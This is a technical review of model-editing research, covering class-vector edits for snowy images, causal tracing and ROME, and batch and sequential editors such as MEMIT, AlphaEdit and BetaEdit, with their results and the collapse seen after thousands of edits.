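For snow, Kim and Do reused the photographs of seven road-related classes from the 2021 test. They computed one class vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from clean pictures of it, then subtracted the difference between the two. Both vectors used an untrained network as the starting point. If that network represents snowy and clean pictures almost alike, the difference is the average snowy representation minus the average clean one, much like a concept vector for snow.

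The table gives average accuracy in per cent for both tests. "Direct matching" trains the network to give the altered images the same representation as clean ones.

| Method | Snow: B/16, B/32, L/14 | Text: B/16, B/32, L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.2, 53.4, 60.2 | 48.9, 76.7, 38.9 |
| Direct matching | 72.0, 73.9, 74.6 | 97.7, 91.1, 87.8 |
| Shift behind a gate | 69.7, 72.2, 71.3 | 88.9, 98.9, 93.3 |
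| Shift trained into the weights | 72.7, 76.2, 78.3 | 98.9, 99.0, 93.3 |

Both versions clearly helped. On snow, the trained version outperformed direct matching by only 0.7 to 3.7 points, or between one and four photographs out of roughly a hundred. The text test is smaller still, with 90 images that are altered copies of pictures of only six kinds of object.

Neither test measures side effects. The snow test contains only snowy photographs of the seven classes. It includes no snowplows or ski slopes, although Kim and Do introduce the problem with buses that the network mistakes for snowplows. The text test contains no real iPods and no task that requires reading. The method also requires a few snowy and clean pictures of the object to be corrected, whereas the 2021 edit carried over from a police van to other vehicles.

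### Moving every digit at once

In the most demanding test of simultaneous edits, Kim and Do tried to make an MNIST classifier label every digit as the next one, so that a 3 would be labeled a 4. They plot the success rate of each change and conclude that the edits remain independent even when several classes change together.

The class vectors alone cannot produce this result, because each image must receive only the shift meant for its class. If the last digit moves to the first, the ten edit vectors are κ₁ − κ₀, κ₂ − κ₁, and so on up to κ₀ − κ₉. They add up to zero, so applying all of them to every image would change nothing. Kim and Do used the version trained into the weights, so the network had to learn from labelled digits which shift to apply. This is a batch edit with examples from every scope, which is easier than adding ten separately made edits to the same weights.

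Digits are also a favourable case because the fine-tuned model separates MNIST's ten classes almost perfectly and each image belongs to exactly one class, so the scopes do not overlap. Related classes may share features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, *SALVE* found one learned feature that was strongly active for "baby", "boy" and "girl". An edit that moved "baby" along such a feature would probably disturb the other two classes, and the MNIST test could not reveal this.

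### A gate around a class

The gate selects a class, which sometimes coincides with a context. Suppose the average bus has the representation b, of length 1, and snow adds a vector s of length 0.6 at right angles to b. A snowy bus, b + s, then has a cosine similarity of 1/√1.36, or 0.86, to the average bus. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the edit applies. A picture of skis in snow, whose representation is at right angles to b, has a similarity of 0 and is not edited. In the original example of roads and ski slopes, a gate for each vehicle class could therefore apply the edit to roads but not to ski slopes.

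But a bus on a dry road has a similarity of 1, so any threshold that includes the snowy bus also includes this one. The threshold selects a cone around the class average, with the most typical images at its centre, whereas an edit for an unusual context should apply near the edge and not at the centre. Subtracting s from the ordinary bus gives b − s, which is as far from the average as the snowy bus was before the edit. The classifier may still recognise the bus, but its representation has changed unnecessarily. Projecting out a concept vector avoids this because it subtracts only as much of the snow direction as the representation contains.

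The gate can also miss the images that most need correcting. If heavy snow adds a vector of length 2, the similarity falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the gate stays closed. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would open the gate for this image of a bus, but also for more images of other classes that resemble buses.

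## Whether finding where a fact is stored tells you where to edit

An engineer editing a model has to decide which weights to change. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* chose a layer by comparing a few late ones on validation images. Researchers who edit language models have often tried to find where the model stores a fact and then edit it there. If this works, it might also help restrict an edit to one context, because an engineer could look for a layer that represents snow on roads differently from snow on ski slopes.

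### Causal tracing

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, so it is a running sum.

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find out which of these vectors matter when a model recalls a fact. They take a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", and run the model in three ways:

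1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the program saves every intermediate vector.
2. **Corrupted run.** The program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model then usually loses the answer.
3. **Restored run.** The model reads the same noisy input, but the program puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The later layers continue from there.

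They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The indirect effect of a vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 0.400, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 per cent of the 0.922 lost through corruption.

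Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

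Meng and colleagues then held the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring vectors. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so the model needs the MLPs above those layers to turn a subject's name into facts about the subject. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the subject's properties when the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

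### From the trace to the ROME edit

ROME applies the rank-one update at the location tracing identified. It changes the second weight matrix of one middle-layer MLP and takes the key at the last token of the subject. To find the new value, it searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues a phrase such as "Space Needle is a".

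The program averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. This removes most traces of the preceding words, so the edit applies wherever the name appears. To restrict an edit to one context, an engineer would need to keep those traces.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of rewordings. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When they tried other tokens and layers, edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the effect in causal tracing peaked. They took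 this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) scores single neurons, rather than whole layers, by their contribution to the answer. Suppressing the chosen neurons weakens the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthens it. In Meng and colleagues' test, the method did poorly at editing. The model preferred the new answer on 28.7 per cent of the edited prompts, compared with 22.2 per cent before any edit.

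### Tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed

Layers 15 and 18 are close, but both are averages across facts. Each fact might be easiest to edit where the model stores it, or the middle layers might be good places to edit wherever a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by tracing and editing the same facts individually.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Editors usually change layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and calculated

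rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97.

Hase and colleagues found little sign that facts are easiest to edit where tracing finds them. The correlation between tracing effect and editing score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

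These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7 per cent must come from its failure in that layer. There was little other variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when the researchers scored rewordings and similar subjects instead, and for other editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

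Tracing did best on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite a noisy subject. Even on that task, tracing added only about three points.

### Overriding a fact without finding it

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to a running sum, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose six middle layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". An edit that adds 10 to the score of "Paris" will change the answer whether it is made before, within or after those layers, but tracing the original model would still identify those six. Real layers also react to the output of earlier layers, so Hase and colleagues find it surprising that edits succeed in so many places.

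Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a fact's exact location within the middle layers should not matter much, and the 2023 result is roughly what one would expect. The result is still evidence against using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, and against treating a successful edit as proof of where the fact was stored.

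Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example of the second mistake. They tried to make a language model answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple fixed shift, heads that a trained classifier had linked to truthfulness worked far better than random ones. When they optimised the edit at each location, random sets of 16 often did just as well as the classifier's choices, and both came close to the result of training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, 5 matched unrestricted training. Their main score measures only whether answers are truthful and informative, so locations that tied on it could still differ in their side effects elsewhere.

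Average traces are not a reliable guide to where to edit either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working in layers where the trace had faded.

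### Targeted unlearning, where location did matter

Overriding a fact may correct a model's answer without making the model forget, because the old information may still be present. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared places to edit by how thoroughly an edit there replaced the original fact. They argue that causal tracing tends to find the parts of the model that turn a fact into an answer, because it measures effects on the output. They looked instead for the earlier step in which the fact is retrieved.

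Their main test used a dataset of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned an equal number of weights at traced or random locations, as well as the whole model. The results are averages over three language models with seven to nine billion parameters.

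When the researchers asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format that was not in the editing data, the lookup edits produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than any alternative did. They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits at traced locations, but only about 20 per cent after lookup edits. In the models edited at traced locations, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

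The advantage was smaller on other tasks. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, most locations worked about equally well. On general facts, lookup edits caused slightly fewer errors about similar subjects. Guo and colleagues also confirm the earlier doubts about causal tracing, since edits at traced locations often did no better than updating the whole model. Their results favour lookup locations over traced ones, mainly in tests that Hase and colleagues did not run.

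Researchers still disagree about whether localisation shows where to edit. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 result that success in unlearning and editing does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. It also notes that nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model, and that checking one localisation method against another is circular. Its testbed avoids this problem by choosing which parameters will store the information before the model is trained on it.

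The other knowledge stored at a location may matter as much as the location itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations had a better trade-off between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. This is consistent with the overlap formula.

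### Rules spread over several layers

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns single facts, so the same layers may not matter for other kinds of knowledge. A classifier's prediction rule applies to many inputs, so it is more like a general rule than a fact about one subject.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a worked example. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b). The model should then also describe it as the square root of the sum and answer 5 for 16 and 9.

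In GPT-J, the traces for formulas and descriptions peaked in layers 2 to 4 and those for instances in layers 13 to 15. In three other models, the traces for formulas and descriptions also peaked in earlier layers than those for instances. The researchers therefore updated the early layers for formulas and descriptions and, separately, the middle layers for instances. They built on MEMIT, an editor that spreads an update over several neighbouring layers.

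The table shows percentage results for the language model Qwen2-7B. The first column of figures measures whether the model applies the new rule to numbers, and the second measures whether it follows the rule consistently in all three forms.

| Edit | Applies rule to numbers | Consistent across forms |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, each form edited independently | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 50.6 | 29.1 |
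| Three separate updates, same layers | 50.6 | 82.5 |
| Three separate updates, layers chosen by tracing | 63.9 | 84.9 |
| Full method, with formula and description sharing an update | 64.6 | 87.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in consistency came from putting all three forms into the model. Moving the updates to the traced layers added only 2.4 points to consistency, but 13.3 points to the model's ability to apply the rule. On LLaMA-3-8B, the gains were 2.0 and 4.9 points.

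This is some evidence that tracing can help when it is used to compare kinds of knowledge instead of individual facts. However, the comparison lacks an important control, in which the instances go in the early layers and the formulas in the middle ones. The gain might therefore come simply from putting the two updates in different layers, where they interfere less.

### Learning where to edit a vision transformer

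In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to choose which weights to edit in an image model. They first narrowed the search by fine-tuning different groups of three consecutive layers in a 12-layer vision transformer, using 100 photographs of volleyballs that it had mistaken for basketballs. Changing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance of generalisation and locality, while changing the attention parts harmed locality.

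The second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the transformer's features for a photograph and returns a mask m, which is 1 for weights to change and 0 for the others. If φ₀ are the original weights and Δ is the change found by T steps of fine-tuning, the edited weights are

φ = φ₀ + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Training uses photographs with a small patch of another image pasted over them. The fine-tuning steps try to make the transformer's prediction for the altered photograph match its prediction for the original. The hypernetwork learns to choose masks that make those steps succeed, with a penalty for selecting many weights. It therefore learns where to edit from the results of editing, without any estimate of where the transformer stores a concept.

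Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,354 natural photographs, grouped by type of error, and on 1,952 generated images in the style of oil paintings or under stage lighting. They measured locality on 2,071 images that the model found hard to classify, because easy images rarely change class. The learned masks balanced generalisation and locality better than the other methods tested. ROME did poorly, but the researchers had applied it to the last MLP, which was outside the range their own search favoured.

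The learned masks were clearly better than random masks of the same size only when the edit changed less than 1.65 per cent of the model's weights. With larger masks, much of the benefit may come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones. In a check on six photographs, masks for the same type of error overlapped much more than masks for different types.

The mask depends on the whole photograph, so photographs of a van in snow and a skier could receive different masks. But the mask determines only which weights change. After the edit, the new weights process every later image, including those of ski slopes. Yang and colleagues edited one photograph at a time. They found that averaging the masks of up to three photographs with the same type of error improved the results, but left batches of different edits to future work.

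*X-Edit* (2026) applies causal tracing to medical vision transformers. It adds noise to the image's embedding, restores the MLP output one layer at a time, and edits the layers that best recover the probability of the correct diagnosis. It chooses these layers separately for each misclassified image, a kind of choice that Hase and colleagues found unhelpful in language models. The model misdiagnoses these images even without added noise, so the trace shows which layers carry its evidence for the right answer, but the mistake may arise elsewhere.

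Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate how individual convolution filters and attention heads affect a prediction. They use these estimates for five editing tasks, including forgetting a class and resisting typographic attacks. Knowing how intervening on a component changes a prediction is closer to what an editor needs than knowing where information is stored.

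### Choosing a layer for a classifier

Trial edits are the best-supported way to choose a layer, but the best layer depends on the editing method. In VGG16, Santurkar and colleagues found that rank-one edits worked better in deeper layers, whereas fine-tuning a single deeper layer seemed to do more harm to classes other than the one used for the edit. An engineer who wants to restrict the snow edit to roads should include ski slopes in the trial, or the comparison will favour the layer where the edit spreads most widely.

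Before editing, an engineer could use the overlap formula to narrow the choice of layer by computing, for each one, how much of the snow edit would carry over to snow under other vehicles and how much to snow on slopes. Suppose these fractions were 0.95 and 0.90 in an early layer, and 0.70 and 0.20 in a later one. Editing the later layer would generalise somewhat less to other vehicles but affect slopes far less. The engineer would still have to test the edited classifier.

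Causal tracing might be more useful here than for choosing where to edit a fact, because it measures where a network carries information. An engineer could add noise only to the van in a photograph of a van in snow, then restore the features saved from the original photograph at the snowy locations, one layer at a time. If the probability of "van" recovered, the snow features in that layer would contain information about the van. An edit could use this information only if the information changed the key along the direction of the update, which the overlaps would show. In a vision transformer, unlike in VGG16, attention can carry information about the van to distant patches of snow as early as the first layer.

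Neither Santurkar and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested whether the context in a layer's keys predicts how well an edit stays within that context. Such a test would need photographs of the same concept on roads and on slopes, edits at several layers, and a separate score for each setting. It could also follow Hase and colleagues in checking whether the overlaps predict anything that the choice of layer alone does not.

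## Writing thousands of facts into a language model

Keeping a language model up to date may require correcting thousands of facts, and most of the corrections will go into the same few layers. If each edit is computed without accounting for the others, the overlap formula predicts that it will also change the output for the other edits' keys. An editor that has all the keys in advance can instead compute a single update for the whole batch. How well this works depends heavily on how similar the keys are.

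### One update for many keys

Let the columns of K be the keys of the new facts, and let the columns of R be the changes that their values need, so that column i of R is vᵢ − Wkᵢ. The change D = W′ − W should produce R at the new keys and do as little as possible at ordinary ones. MEMIT, the editor presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, minimises the sum of the two errors:

‖DK − R‖² + the sum of ‖Dkⱼ‖² over the ordinary keys kⱼ.

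The second part equals the trace of DCDᵀ, where C is again the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives (DK − R)Kᵀ + DC = 0. Collecting the terms in D gives D(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, so

W′ = W + RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT estimates C by averaging kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text and multiplying the average by λ, which sets how strongly the update retains old associations relative to new ones (*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, 2026). λ is typically 15,000, so the formula weighs the new facts against 15,000 typical old ones.

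For a single key k∗, the formula makes only a fraction q/(1 + q) of the requested change, where q = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, while ROME's rank-one update makes the full change. ROME generalised better to rewordings when there were only a few edits, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* suggests that this is because its update is exact.

### Two keys that nearly coincide

Suppose C is the identity matrix and two keys, k₁ and k₂, have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their values need to change by r₁ and r₂. Two rank-one edits, each computed from the original weights, add up to r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ. Multiplying this sum by k₁ gives r₁ + 0.6r₂, and multiplying it by k₂ gives r₂ + 0.6r₁, so each fact also receives 60 per cent of the change meant for the other. If the engineer instead computes the second edit on the already edited model, the second fact is exactly right, but the first value changes by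 0.64r₁ + 0.6r₂ instead of r₁.

A joint update removes the leak. As the penalty on ordinary keys shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the exact solution R(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ, which in this example is

D = [r₁(k₁ − 0.6k₂)ᵀ + r₂(k₂ − 0.6k₁)ᵀ] / 0.64.

The vector k₁ − 0.6k₂ is at right angles to k₂, so the first term does not affect the second fact. Likewise, the second term does not affect the first.

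This independence requires a larger D when similar keys need different changes. The table shows the size of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) as a multiple of the length of r.

| Cosine between keys | Both need r | One needs r, the other −r | One needs r, the other must not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 14.14 | 7.09 |

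When two keys have a cosine of 0.99, making opposite changes to their outputs requires an update ten times larger than when the keys are orthogonal. This update also greatly amplifies the change in output for any other key with a component along k₁ − k₂. MEMIT's compromise formula avoids such large updates by making only part of each requested change. With C = 0.01 I, it makes 99 per cent of the requested changes when the keys are orthogonal, but only half of two opposite changes when the cosine is 0.99.

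The last column has the same form as the snow edit, with r as the change for snow on a road and no change for snow on a ski slope. An exact solution exists whenever the two keys differ, but at a cosine of 0.99, keeping the slope unchanged makes the update seven times as large as it would be if only the road were edited.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, prove a general version of this limit for groups of related facts. For two facts, it reduces to

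‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ × ‖k₁ − k₂‖,

where ‖W′‖ is the most by which the edited matrix can stretch a vector. If the keys are close and the target values far apart, the matrix needs a large stretch.

Huang and colleagues also compared five editors on GPT-J, grouping the edits by how close the edited key was to the keys of related facts. Moderately close keys helped related facts change along with the edit, but very close keys could hinder this when the facts needed different values. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited key. These results are correlations in naturally occurring data, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, but they are consistent with the geometry. Their own editor plans the new values of related facts together and rejects an edit if the planned values no longer produce the intended answers.

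### Ten thousand facts in one batch

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the program first searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the subject's vector after layer 8. The edits must close the gap between this vector and the current one. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After editing each layer, the program recomputes the keys and gaps, because the edit has changed what the later layers receive.

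The test in the 2022 paper wrote 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J. The first column of figures shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
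| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME scored about the same as random guessing between the two answers that each test compares. Fine-tuning did well on the edited prompts but left the model unable to write normal text. MEMIT clearly did best, although its score on similar subjects fell by almost ten points, and by about 11 on the larger GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

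Mixing different kinds of fact did not make editing with MEMIT harder. When the researchers combined two relations in batches of up to 700 edits, the score was close to the average of the two relations edited separately. But they had removed requests that gave conflicting answers to the same question about a subject. CounterFact's edits also nearly always concern different subjects, which keeps most of the keys well apart.

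### Keeping updates out of directions already in use

MEMIT's formula penalizes changes along directions in which ordinary keys often have large components. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent such changes entirely. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. A large eigenvalue means that these keys have large components along that eigenvector. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 become the columns of a matrix U, and multiplying a vector by P = UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies in their span.

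The editor may make only changes of the form DP. If PK₀ were exactly zero, (W + DP)K₀ would equal WK₀, and the layer would return every preserved value unchanged. The full update is

RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of earlier edits. Their term penalises changes to facts that the engineer has already edited.

For one exact edit under this restriction, the overlap becomes kᵀPk∗ / (k∗ᵀPk∗), which is zero for every key k that lies entirely in the protected directions. The restriction also limits what the engineer can edit. If k∗ lies entirely in those directions, then Pk∗ = 0 and no permitted change can affect it. This suggests that protecting a large sample of ski slopes could also block the edit to snow on roads, unless the two kinds of snow differ along an unprotected direction.

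In the main test, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT, and scored 67.9 per cent on similar subjects, compared with 51.6. The unedited model scored 89.5 on similar subjects, so AlphaEdit still had considerable side effects. On GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.6 per cent of the edited prompts, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly on similar subjects, where it scored 75.5 per cent against MEMIT's 63.6. AlphaEdit also preserved LLaMA3's scores on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, whereas other editors had brought them close to zero by 2,000.

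The guarantee is only approximate. In practice, ordinary keys have at least a small component in every direction, so no true null space exists and AlphaEdit treats small eigenvalues as zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much the layer's output for preserved keys changed over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3. With AlphaEdit, this leakage grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT.

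The method's success also depends on the model. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the 2,000-edit scores on all three original models and got 99.8 per cent success on Qwen2.5-3B, but only 45.3 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. They attribute the low Gemma score to an extra normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the edit in a way the formula does not account for. Phi-3 scored 48.9 per cent, but it had scored 46.4 before any editing and gave nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong answers, so the test may have a more basic problem on that model.

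### Collapse during long sequences

Corrections to a deployed model usually arrive over time, so an engineer cannot make them all in one batch. Repeated editing can eventually cause what researchers call collapse, where the model can no longer answer any questions, even ones unrelated to the edits.

The editor strongly affects how soon this collapse happens. In tests by Singh, ROME's retention of earlier edits and its locality had both fallen to zero by the 25th edit on GPT-2 XL, and the same collapse occurred on GPT-J. MEMIT kept both at 100 per cent at every recorded checkpoint in the same kind of test on GPT-J. Singh therefore withdrew an earlier claim that weight editing in general becomes unstable when repeated. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had found a smaller advantage for MEMIT. When GPT-J was edited one fact at a time, MEMIT lost about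 a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although its new edits succeeded less reliably and accuracy on neighbouring facts declined throughout.

On some models, MEMIT delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability were stable at first, fell rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost vanished by the end.

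AlphaEdit has limits too. Suresh and Hariharan extended their test to 10,000 edits on four models. After 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact was 48 to 49 per cent on all four, which is chance level for this score. After 10,000, it was still at chance on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, but 69.4 per cent on LLaMA3-8B and 97.8 per cent on GPT-J.

The recovery on GPT-J is suspicious. If both figures come from one continuous run, at least 95 per cent of the first 5,000 edits must work at the end, although fewer than half worked midway. Further editing is unlikely to repair damaged weights in this way. Liu and colleagues found 95.9 per cent success for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, using a stricter score and making one edit at a time. Their result also suggests that something went wrong in the intermediate measurement. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real.

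In their tests, LLaMA3-8B lost general ability more gradually. Its F1 score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar stayed stable until about 5,000 edits, then declined sharply. An engineer who checks only the edited facts could miss a change in the model's safety behaviour.

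### What long sequences do to the weights

One proposed cause of collapse is that the total change to the weights becomes too large. Liu and colleagues compared editors that ignore earlier edits with "history-aware" ones, which add the earlier keys to the matrix of directions to protect. On LLaMA3, the total change grew much faster when the editor ignored earlier edits, and collapse followed. They prove that history-aware editing produces a smaller total change, assuming that no two updates point in opposing directions.

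Making each update smaller worked less well than protecting the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues tried doubling λ, protecting random subject keys instead of the earlier ones, and deleting the small entries of each update. These changes slowed the growth somewhat but also reduced editing success, so the benefit of protecting the earlier keys does not come only from limiting changes to the weights.

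The joint formula helps explain why. In a single layer with fixed keys and target values, a history-aware sequence of MEMIT edits ends at the same matrix as one large batch, because after every edit the total change satisfies D(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ for all the facts so far. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, the second edit would use the direction k₂ − 0.6k₁ and leave the first fact unchanged. In a real network, the two results differ because edits in one layer change the keys in later layers, and the program chooses each target value using a model that earlier edits have altered.

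Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of the damage matters as well as its size. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the input directions vᵢ are mutually orthogonal, as are the output directions uᵢ. Each σᵢ says how strongly the matrix passes on the part of its input that lies along vᵢ. The terms with the largest σᵢ are the dominant ones.

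In LLaMA3's MLP matrices, the dominant terms that make up 5 per cent of the sum of all the σᵢ were enough to recover 62.6 per cent of the model's original performance on general language tasks. Adding random changes to the dominant terms sharply reduced performance, while adding random changes of the same size to the weakest terms had little effect. This is good evidence that two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of harm.

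The evidence from actual editing is weaker because it is correlational. During the 2,000 MEMIT edits, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the originals. But the overall similarity of the dominant part dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits, when the model's performance was already deteriorating.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, REVIVE, expresses each proposed update in terms of the original weight matrix's singular directions and deletes every component that involves a dominant input or output direction. It can be added to existing editors. On LLaMA3, MEMIT with REVIVE still succeeded on 83.5 per cent of 10,000 ZsRE edits, made in batches of 100, whereas MEMIT alone degraded rapidly. They also tested sequences of up to 20,000 edits. AlphaEdit avoids directions that are common among the keys, whereas REVIVE avoids those that the weight matrix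 amplifies most.

A third explanation is that successive edits reuse the same weights. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* examined ten edits to a vision-language model made with MEND, an editor that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes. The weights that changed most varied among the early edits, but in later edits they were usually from the same small set, which the paper calls the "edit core". Most pairs of updates also pointed in similar directions, so their effects accumulated instead of cancelling. This is a small sample from one editor, and a trained editor may produce patterns that a formula such as MEMIT's does not.

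The paper's own editor restricts changes to a fixed set of orthogonal directions and records how much past inputs have used each one. Later edits change heavily used directions less. This record serves much the same purpose as the earlier keys in a history-aware editor, but its size stays constant as the number of edits grows.

### BetaEdit: 10,000 edits, one at a time

BetaEdit, an editor by Liu and colleagues, combines several of these protections. It keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores the penalty for changing preserved values, since the projection alone lets some changes through. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the knowledge the projection protects. Recomputing the projection is slow, so BetaEdit does it only once every 1,000 edits.

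The tests used a batch size of one, the hardest setting, and scored edits more strictly than the original MEMIT and AlphaEdit tests did. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's most probable output, not just more probable than the old answer. Each cell gives the success rates on CounterFact, in per cent, after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits. All three editors took earlier edits into account.

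| Editor | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.0 / 85.3 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 98.0 / 90.3 / 78.5 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 |

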